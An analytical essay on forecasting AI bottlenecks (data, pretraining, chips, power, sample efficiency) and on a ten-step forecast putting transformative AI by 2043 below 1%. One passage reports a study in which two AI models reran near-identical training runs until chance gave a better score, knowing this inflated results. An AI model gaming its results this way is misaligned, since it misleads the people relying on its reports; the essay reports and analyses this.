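| Atomic bomb | Dependence on a fission chain reaction | Combined enrichment methods, and implosion | About a year late | The intended enemy changed |
| Smaller chip features | The need to print quickly and cheaply | Immersion, then EUV | EUV 13 years late | No |
| COVID-19 vaccines | The spike protein as a target | Several kinds of vaccine | First doses early, mass supply late | Partly, from stopping the spread to preventing severe illness |
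| HIV vaccine | A varied, well-hidden virus that causes lifelong infection | No vaccine, but effective preventive drugs | Four decades overdue | Yes, for those who count the drugs |
| 10 GHz processors | Heat | Parallel cores | Not reached | Yes |
| Commercial fusion power | Very hot gas, and the need for a durable, affordable plant | Net fusion energy in one laboratory | Five decades after Bhabha's date | Partly, as "net energy" became a milestone |

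The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the alternatives relied on separate mechanisms. Plutonium did not depend on enrichment, implosion did not need two pieces to meet at high speed, and immersion did not need new lens crystals. The HIV vaccines all ran into the virus's variability, and the faster transistors all ran into heat, although each group had looked varied. This pattern is easy to exaggerate in hindsight, because people tend to look for one cause behind a string of failures. However, Gelsinger described the heat problem before it stopped clock speeds from rising, and scientists knew by the late 1980s that HIV varied enormously.

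Quick tests helped with COVID-19 vaccines, and slow ones hindered HIV vaccines and fusion. But test speed alone did not determine the outcome, since engineers could test processors quickly and still could not get around the heat problem, while EUV arrived after decades of slow work. The evidence on money is weaker because all six efforts had large budgets, so comparing them can't show what happens without one. The history of EUV does suggest that continued funding matters, because the technology would probably have been abandoned in the 2000s if Intel and ASML had stopped paying for it.

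Two of the apparent failures count as successes if the goal is broadened. This is legitimate when the new goal serves the original purpose, as preventive drugs do for someone at risk of HIV. But if a forecast named a particular technology, it is a mistake to count a substitute as a success. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by writing down beforehand which substitutes they would accept.

Even the technologies that succeeded were often late. The atomic bomb and EUV both missed their target dates, and COVID-19 vaccines met theirs only if success is measured by the first authorisation. In the late 1990s, a forecaster could reasonably have been confident that chips would keep improving while giving EUV little chance of reaching mass production by 2006.

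These six cases can't show how often many-routes arguments succeed. Three reached their original goal, but the cases were chosen to illustrate both results, which tends to produce a roughly even split. Even in a random sample of six, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

### Larger collections of forecasts

The best remedy is to check every forecast on an old list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, discusses one such check. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts later graded the forecasts for Richard Albright and judged about 45% accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear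 explosives were among the lowest-rated.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. They may not have expected that many to come true, but Muehlhauser finds support elsewhere in the book for the reading that they did. A separate list gives "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. Each of the 100 main forecasts should therefore have had a probability above 83%, so the fact that only 45% came true suggests extreme overconfidence.

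The comparison has weaknesses. Some forecasts were so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had come true, and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 for their own probabilities. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were judged correct, a much higher share than for the rest. The average success rate across all technologies may therefore be too low for a field that is improving quickly and steadily, and too high for other fields.

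Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a more statistical approach that extrapolates from records of a technology's cost or performance over time. Researchers can test this method by hiding the later part of each record and trying to predict it. The method works only for technologies that have such a record, so it is of little use for forecasting goals that nobody has reached, such as commercial fusion.

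Neither approach measures how often people get around a known obstacle. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations without saying what stood in the way or how many routes there were. To find the rate, someone would have to go through old technical roadmaps, record each obstacle with its proposed routes and target date, and check how each one turned out. The chip industry's roadmaps would be a good place to start, because they set dated targets and identified problems that still lacked solutions.

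## AI's predicted bottlenecks and what happened to them

People who expect AI progress to stall usually name the obstacle, which makes their predictions easier to check than most technology forecasts. Developers may remove the obstacle, or they may get around it by spending more money or time or accepting lower quality. It may also still be slowing progress. Continued improvement in AI doesn't show which of these happened, because AI can improve quickly even while something is holding it back.

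### Deep learning's "wall"

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning means training large neural networks on examples. Marcus argued that making these networks bigger would not be enough to make them trustworthy or good at reasoning, and recommended combining them with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

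The title was wrong as a prediction that progress was about to stall. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and its models have since produced important new mathematics. The complaint about reliability has held up better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

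Developers have also partly adopted Marcus's remedy, since AI agents now write and run computer programs, which follow explicit rules. The essay was wrong about the pace of progress, but it described a weakness that still limits AI, so its failed forecast doesn't show that sceptics are always wrong about obstacles.

### Running out of text

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably use up the high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, they revised the estimate to between 2026 and 2032 for all public human-written text, partly because developers had learned to get more out of ordinary web pages.

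*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much improvements in data had contributed to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained software to pick out the pages that improve a model most.

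These results may not apply to the largest models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and so gain less from careful selection. Patel and Han also point out that selecting from a fixed stock of text can bring only limited gains. If text written by AI can't extend the stock, pretraining will lose its main source of progress. They had no particular reason to expect AI-written text to fail in this way, but they did not test it.

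In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson writes that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality web data, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The size of the slowdown is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how AI would have progressed with more web data. On Davidson's account, someone who said in 2022 that data would hold AI back and someone who said that AI would keep advancing could both have been right.

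### The pretraining slowdown of 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading AI companies' newest models were improving less than expected despite more spending on pretraining. The next month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there was only one internet. By then OpenAI had released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

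Outsiders could not check the reports until Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own record of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record uses *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Researchers give the model a text it has not seen and note the probability it assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that came next. They take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results, so a lower figure means better prediction.

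overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In other words, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct continuation rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

The record supports the reports of a slowdown, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models still became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

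Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. If so, reinforcement learning produced uneven gains, which is one drawback of this alternative route.

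Pretraining then recovered. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old rate.

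Whether to extrapolate the new rate depends on what caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. A company can do that only once, so the pace should drop when the backlog runs out. The shape of the graph may also result partly from how it was measured, a concern Mowshowitz attributes to the researcher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it changed how it divides text into pieces.

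If gw is right, the 2024 slowdown came from one company's engineering problems, and people who treated it as a limit on the method overgeneralized. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the loss there also falls over time.

Better pretraining may no longer be a required step. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Pretraining and reinforcement learning would then be partly separate routes. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge, which later training helps it to use, so reinforcement learning would still build on whatever pretraining has achieved.

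### Power, chips, data and latency

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade given four obstacles. They measured size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Training GPT-4 had taken roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Obstacle | Why it limits training | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
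|---|---|---|
| Power | Data centres can get only so much electricity, even if a company spreads one run over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Factories can't quickly expand advanced packaging and the supply of fast memory | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | The stock of text, images and video is finite | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Each training step must finish before the next begins, and signals take time to travel between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

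A training run has to fit within all four limits, so the tightest one determines how large it can be. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Their forecast was optimistic even though any of the four limits could stop progress, because they estimated how far away each limit was instead of giving each one a moderate chance of stopping progress.

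Power and chips have so far limited the size of training runs more than latency and data have. The 2024 estimate for a single site was 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and AI companies scheduled their first one-gigawatt sites for 2026. Some companies paid for other sources of power rather than wait for slow grid connections. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, which drew complaints about pollution.

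Chip supply still limits AI developers, but some more than others. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) explains that the company doesn't have 100,000 chips and can therefore compete only by training more efficiently. Magic matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less computation, for around $0.5 million. A training run ten times larger then beat every public open base model at predicting text. Magic estimates that achieving the same result with older methods would have cost over $100 million.

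This is a strong example of software making up for a shortage of chips. But it took years of research, and larger companies can use the same kind of efficiency gain on far more hardware, so chips still matter.

### Would data stop an intelligence explosion?

The sharpest current dispute is about data and a software intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI software makes progress accelerate without more hardware. In September 2026 Davidson considered four objections and argued that none would stop the acceleration. The last column of the table shows what each answer depends on.

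| Objection | Davidson's answer | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs millions of recorded examples to learn each job | AI researchers will invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does | A sample-efficient learning algorithm |
| Training data can't keep growing exponentially | Better software means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data | Continued gains in efficiency |
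| Human experts can't supply data above human level | AI can set itself hard problems, check the answers and think for longer to produce better examples | Reliable ways to check the results |
| No human writing will explain the techniques that AI invents | AI can write many varied examples of each technique, or learn from fewer | Good synthetic data, or a sample-efficient learning algorithm |

Davidson accepts that the last two obstacles will slow AI down, but argues that they will slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But the total rises from 21 months to 31.5, so the answer to whether all three will happen within two years changes from "yes" to "no".

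The argument also depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at each stage, so that the improvements took 2, 4 and 8 times as long, each would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson expects the handicap from the fourth obstacle to shrink instead, because a company that finds a way to teach its models new techniques can reuse it for later techniques.

Before any of this can happen, AI has to automate AI research, and Davidson is much less confident about this step. There is plenty of data about writing code, but little that demonstrates good judgement about which research to do. What models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to carry over poorly to other tasks. If that continues, developers may have to build training data for most parts of the research process, which Davidson thinks could cause a significant delay. The case against data bottlenecks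 is therefore weakest for the step needed to automate AI research by 2028.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* collects replies from people who expect longer delays. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, stresses tacit knowledge, which experts use but have never written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each action, companies would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects many such delays to add several years to an intelligence explosion.

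Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for training AI models. To build one that teaches models to resist hidden malicious instructions, the company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and few good ones are available to hire. McIntyre has direct experience of this bottleneck, but only with current methods, and he accepts that it could ease.

Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", but has also named specific routes and explained why each might work, which gives critics claims to test.

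### Four routes to the same algorithm

Several of Davidson's answers rely on AI becoming as *sample-efficient* as people, meaning that it learns a new skill from as few examples. People show that this is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more experience. Davidson lists four routes:

- Researchers find better algorithms for training a model from scratch.
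- Models get better at learning from whatever is in front of them while they work, without retraining. This is called *in-context learning*.
- AI expands a small amount of real data into a large amount of useful synthetic data.
- Researchers find a new paradigm to replace current deep learning.

There is recent evidence for the second route. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports a test in which models play a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially with practice. The test covers only one game, but no model could do this a few months earlier. For training from scratch, Davidson admits that nobody knows how much language models' sample efficiency has improved.

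All four routes depend on the same three conditions. In Davidson's account, they mostly succeed because a software intelligence explosion has already begun and huge numbers of AI researchers are working on them. They must also carry over to messy real-world work, although AI will have developed them mainly on digital tasks. The third condition is that companies are willing to share enough data about their real-world work.

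The first condition is a shared cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an explosion, and each of four routes has a 40% chance of working by the deadline if it happens and no chance otherwise. The chance that at least one works is then 44%. If the routes were independent, each with the same 20% overall chance, it would be 59%.

On the second condition, Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero, the method that trained it, mastered both games. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. The distinction is correct, and many sceptics overlook it. But chess and Go both have exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can play millions of games overnight, and most jobs have none of these. The examples are also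 selective, because people remember the methods that transferred. *Transformer* cites self-driving cars, whose developers also used simulated practice but needed decades because safety limited how fast they could test on the road.

Davidson estimates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would give AI about 300 years of experience of a job. That would be plenty for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, but almost nothing for one that needs thousands of times more data, so the third condition also depends heavily on the sample-efficient algorithm. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage. Davidson replies that AI companies can pay them well, or train an AI that only the companies supplying the data may use.

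Transformer observes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing. Both think new discoveries are necessary. One expects them within months once AI is doing the research, while the other expects them to take five years, twenty or longer. That difference determines the answer in a forecast for 2028 but hardly matters in one for 2060.

### Six unsolved problems

Some sceptics make a broader claim, that basic research problems stand between current systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think and learn as well as a person. One such list has six:

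- Hierarchical planning, or breaking a task into subtasks that have subtasks of their own
- Continual learning, or learning all the time instead of only during training
- Learning from video
- Data efficiency, or learning from a few examples
- Generalisation, or coping with situations unlike those in the training data
- Reliability, or getting things right 99.999% of the time where people do

The argument is that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems, and that AGI is therefore very unlikely within five to ten years. If a forecaster gave each problem an independent 50% chance of a solution within ten years, the chance of solving all six would be 1.6%.

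The problems are not independent, however. Davidson suspects that poor data efficiency and poor generalisation are the same weakness, since both make AI bad at tasks for which it has little data. A system that could learn from a few examples would also have much of what continual learning requires. If one breakthrough would solve all three problems, the chain would have four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the overall probability would be about 6%.

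It is also doubtful that every item is required. AI research consists mainly of text, code and numbers, so AI could probably automate it without learning from video. The goal of continual learning can be partly met without retraining. The models in Ou's test improved over ten games without it, which may be enough for many jobs. Reliability is the hardest item to dismiss, given Hong's results, although a company can use an unreliable researcher if checking the work is much cheaper than doing it. These points and the general improvement in AI since the list appeared make the claim of "no progress on any" untenable, but they don't show that the remaining problems are close to solved.

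### Between "all required" and "any will do"

Many bottlenecks fit neither a chain of required steps nor a list of alternative routes. AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, but each can partly replace the other. For example, a company short of computing power can have its researchers design smaller and better experiments.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If L is research labour and C is computing power, both measured relative to today's level, and the two have equal weight, then

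output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

When σ is close to zero, the scarcer input limits progress and adding more of the other has almost no effect, just as a chain of required steps stops if one is missing. When σ is very large, either input can replace the other, like alternative routes to the same result. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour while computing power stays fixed. The table shows how many times faster research becomes.

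| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, there is a limit to how much AI can speed up research, and small differences in the elasticity change that limit a lot. Two people could agree that computing power is a bottleneck and still disagree about whether AI could make research twice as fast or sixteen times as fast.

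Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from records of staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which implies no ceiling. When they accounted for the yearly rise in computing power needed for experiments on the best models, the estimate fell to about zero. The data from these four companies are therefore consistent with either a 35-fold acceleration or none. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

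The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In September, Davidson wrote that if software progress would be half as fast without larger and larger training runs, this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. In November, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is probably small. Davidson reasons that AI companies probably measure their software progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time, so the growth of training runs can't have inflated the figures much. How often the companies measure progress is a guess, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

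### Weak links in AI research

The same formula applies to the many tasks that make up a job. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that an economy's tasks have an elasticity below 1, so the tasks that improve slowly, which they call *weak links*, hold back the rest. In their model, fitted to the history of American automation, AI accelerates growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

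Suppose a research project consists of ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5. AI makes nine of them ten times faster and leaves the tenth unchanged. The tasks are now 9.1 times faster on average, but the project is only 5.3 times faster. Even infinite speed on the nine tasks could not make the project more than ten times faster. Parallel processors face the same limit when part of a program has to run one step after another.

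A weak link can also disappear if AI later speeds up the tenth task as much as the others, which takes the project from 5.3 to 10 times faster. Progress can therefore look modest for years and then jump near the end. The forecast in Jones and Tonetti's model depends on AI taking over tasks at roughly the pace of earlier machines. People can also move to the tasks that AI can't do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in Import AI that they will raise the quality of that remaining work, although he concedes that a critic may be right about the limit it imposes.

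A forecaster who accepts the weak-link argument should look for the tasks that AI does worst. Epoch AI has made a first attempt to list them. It divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating is a poor guide to the overall speed of research if the lowest-rated tasks are essential.

Tests so far suggest large gains on well-defined tasks and much smaller ones on research as a whole. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. If half of a researcher's work sped up this much and the other half didn't change, the researcher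 would work about 1.3 times as fast overall.

Complete projects are harder for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts two case studies of open-ended work with the narrow, easily checked tasks on which agents have done well. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent the training technique mentioned earlier. Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower, which reduces the figure to the 15% reported earlier. Fable 5's method did not help.

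Besides a shortage of ideas, the models had trouble reporting results honestly and carrying out a known idea. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. A person therefore had to check everything the models claimed. Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, yet they could not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several bad results.

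This tested only one technique, and Owen and Bye expect models to keep improving quickly. They found that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. AI companies hold the most direct evidence about how much AI speeds up research, and little of it is public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

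## The ten-step forecast for 2043, reworked with alternative routes

Naming a single bottleneck doesn't show how likely it is to stop AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance of getting past each of ten obstacles and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance at about 10% to 45%. Neither was a sceptic about AI in general. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an OpenAI engineer who had won prizes in forecasting tournaments.

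### What counts as transformative

The contest asked about AI that people could "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in large-scale use by 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including training and any robot body. The limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less than that.

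The definition still excludes many capable systems. An AI as intelligent as a person, which advised governments and wrote best-selling books, would not count if it cost too much to run. Neither would robots that could do most manual work but were too expensive to replace low-paid workers.

### The ten steps

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Main reasoning |
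|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Progress is fast, but driving, walking and radiology took longer than experts expected |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | People need up to 30 years to master complex work |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | Matching the brain's computing power on 2023 chips would cost at least 10,000 times too much |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | The world might need 40 million a year, at about $200,000 each |
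| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | The need could be anywhere from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion |
| Regulation does not cause a fatal delay | 70% | Mass unemployment and security fears would push governments to act |
| AI itself does not cause one | 90% | An early system might advise people to slow down |
| War does not | 70% | A severe war has a 40% chance, and a 75% chance of delaying AI past the deadline |
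| Pandemics do not | 90% | Natural and engineered pandemics each have a 5% chance of doing so |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | A depression has a 10% chance, and half of them would delay AI too long |

Most of the drop in probability comes from the early steps. The first three multiply to 3.8%, and the first five to 1.1%. The five possible disruptions then reduce that 1.1% to 38% of its value.

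For the second step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe an AI chef who learns by baking a hundred soufflés, improving the recipe after each one. A faster computer does not make the soufflés bake faster. They suggest three ways round this: realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many machines that practise at once and share what they learn. The 40% covers all three, so the estimate for this step already accounts for some alternative routes. If the three were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about a 16% chance of succeeding.

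The third step has the lowest probability and the most elaborate calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023. They divided the amount of computing AI might need into ten bands, from a tiny fraction of a brain's to that of 100,000 brains or more, and gave each band a 10% chance. They combined these chances with a forecast that computing would probably become 10 or 100 times cheaper. More than 60% of the resulting probability comes from the lowest band, in which AI needs no more than 10¹⁶ operations a second.

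### How they defended the chain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge the usual objections to chain estimates. They cite Gwern's essay on alternative routes and Silver's forecast about Trump, and concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small result.

They reply that the steps are generic enough to allow different routes. The first step, for example, allows any algorithm that works. They make one specific assumption, that AI will run on ordinary transistors, and give a replacement less than a 1% chance of arriving on a large scale in time. The history of chip improvements supports that estimate, since the six they list took between 12 and 40 years to go from prototype to mass production.

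They write that they estimated conditional probabilities by picturing a world on its way to transformative AI and adjusting their numbers to fit. In that world, companies build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, so the 46% is well above their unconditional figure. Governments are also more alarmed, which makes regulation and war more likely.

They also ran the chain for 2100 and got 41%. The learning step disappears because an AI invented in 2060 could train for 30 years and still be ready by 2100. This shows that a long chain can give a high probability, but not that the inputs for 2043 are right.

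### Objections and replies

Several readers online dismissed the paper as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Other critics were more useful because they said which steps they thought were wrong.

Some argued that the learning and robot steps are not required. Language models already learn to write much faster than children do, and developers can copy a skill from one model to any number of others. AI also doesn't need robots if it can hire people to do physical work. One author replied that driving had proved slow to learn because feedback from real roads is expensive, and that if everyone still has to go to work, AI has not taken over nearly all jobs. The second reply is fair, given the definition. Even without the robot step, the overall probability is only 0.7%, and without the learning step as well, it is 1.7%.

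Another critic pointed out that the contest's organisers cared mainly about the danger of advanced AI, and a superhuman system could be dangerous however much it cost to run. Dropping the steps for running cost and robots raises the total to about 4%, and dropping chips and power too raises it to 9%. These are forecasts of a different outcome, so they don't refute the 0.4%, but they show how much of the low figure comes from the definition.

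A deeper objection is that the steps can compensate for one another. Better software needs fewer chips, and a more capable AI can work with a clumsier robot. The critic compared the chain to estimating the chance that the sum of five uncertain quantities will be above average by calculating the chance that all five will be. If the quantities are independent and each is as likely to be above average as below, the chance that all five are above is 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50%. The paper allows for compensation within the running-cost step, where efficient software can offset expensive hardware, but not between that step and the others.

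The 70% estimate for the war step depends heavily on Taiwan, which made almost all of the most advanced chips. But the earlier steps assume that chip production has already grown enormously, and by then it would probably have spread to other countries. One author called this "a great criticism" and accepted that the figure might be too close to the present situation. Raising it to 85% would only increase the total from 0.40% to 0.49%.

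The critic also questioned the order of the steps. The paper gives the first five only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, so if they do happen, it will probably be shortly before the deadline. The critic argued that a war or pandemic would then have almost no time to interfere, which would make a 62% chance of disruption far too high. The author replied that the disruptions come earlier and delay a project that would otherwise have succeeded. On that reading, the order of the steps is logical rather than chronological, and even a short delay can make the project miss the deadline. The critic still objected that the paper justifies its high risks of war and regulation partly by assuming that impressive AI already exists, which might be true for only some of the twenty years. The author replied that human-level AI would probably arrive well before it became cheap and widespread.

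The same critic noticed that the chain has five steps for events that slow AI down and none for events that speed it up, such as an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an early AI or a surge in investment. If each of these has a 5% chance of enabling a project to meet a date it would otherwise miss, the total rises to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. The author agreed that the paper had left out such events and that including them was "very reasonable". However, the critic's calculation assumes that no disruption can stop a project that has been sped up. If such a project has the same 38% chance of avoiding disruption as any other, the 14% falls to about 6%.

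The author and one of the critics agreed that they differed mainly over how quickly AI would improve itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected little help from early systems. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, but neither led to explosive growth. They added that millions of clever people already work on other things, so AI research is not limited by a shortage of brains. An AI that costs as much as a person would therefore change less than people imagine.

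### Learning speed, running cost and robots in late 2026

AI now learns quickly where practice is digital and a computer can check the result. Developers can run thousands of attempts at a programming task in parallel, and in Ou's board-game test the newest models improved with practice. Slow physical practice remains a problem. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they took many years to develop. The second step is therefore partly complete for office work and far from complete for manual work.

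Running cost looks like much less of an obstacle than it did in 2023. A language model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters, writing 50 tokens a second, does about 10¹³ operations a second. A thousand copies would do 10¹⁶, which is the top of the paper's cheapest band and would cost $25 an hour at the 2023 prices it used. Real costs are higher because chips that generate text run well below full speed. Companies also keep the sizes of their best models secret.

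The cost of a job also includes the experiments the AI runs and the time people spend checking its work, as in Owen and Bye's test. An AI able to do nearly every job might also be much larger than current models. Even so, raising this step alone from 16% to 90% would lift the whole forecast from 0.4% to 2.2%.

Robots have made more progress on price than on skill. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot at $20,000, a tenth of the price the paper allowed for. It planned to have people guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Manufacturers worldwide shipped fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots that year. The paper's figure of 40 million robots a year could include simpler machines on wheels, but production would still have to grow enormously, and buyers will not order millions of robots until the machines can do the work.

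### What one shared cause does to the total

Suppose the first five figures were really unconditional, and AI greatly speeds up its own development in 30% of worlds. The table shows an assumed high probability for each step in those worlds, and the probability the step must then have in the other worlds to keep the published average.

| Step | Published figure | AI speeds up its own development (30% of worlds) | It does not (70% of worlds) |
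|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 95% | 45% |
| Learning speed | 40% | 90% | 19% |
| Running cost | 16% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Robots | 60% | 90% | 47% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 80% | 31% |
| All five | 1.1% | 31% | 0.02% |

The chance of completing all five steps is now about 9% (0.3 × 31%, plus a negligible amount from the slower worlds). Multiplying that by the 38% chance of avoiding every disruption gives 3.5%, almost nine times the published total, even though no step has become more likely overall.

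This is an illustration, not a corrected forecast. If the published numbers are truly conditional, it doesn't apply and the forecast stays at 0.4%. In the illustration, the correct conditional probabilities for the five steps are 60, 53, 41, 90 and 80%. Someone who made the same assumptions but wrote 60, 40, 16, 60 and 46% would be making the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver.

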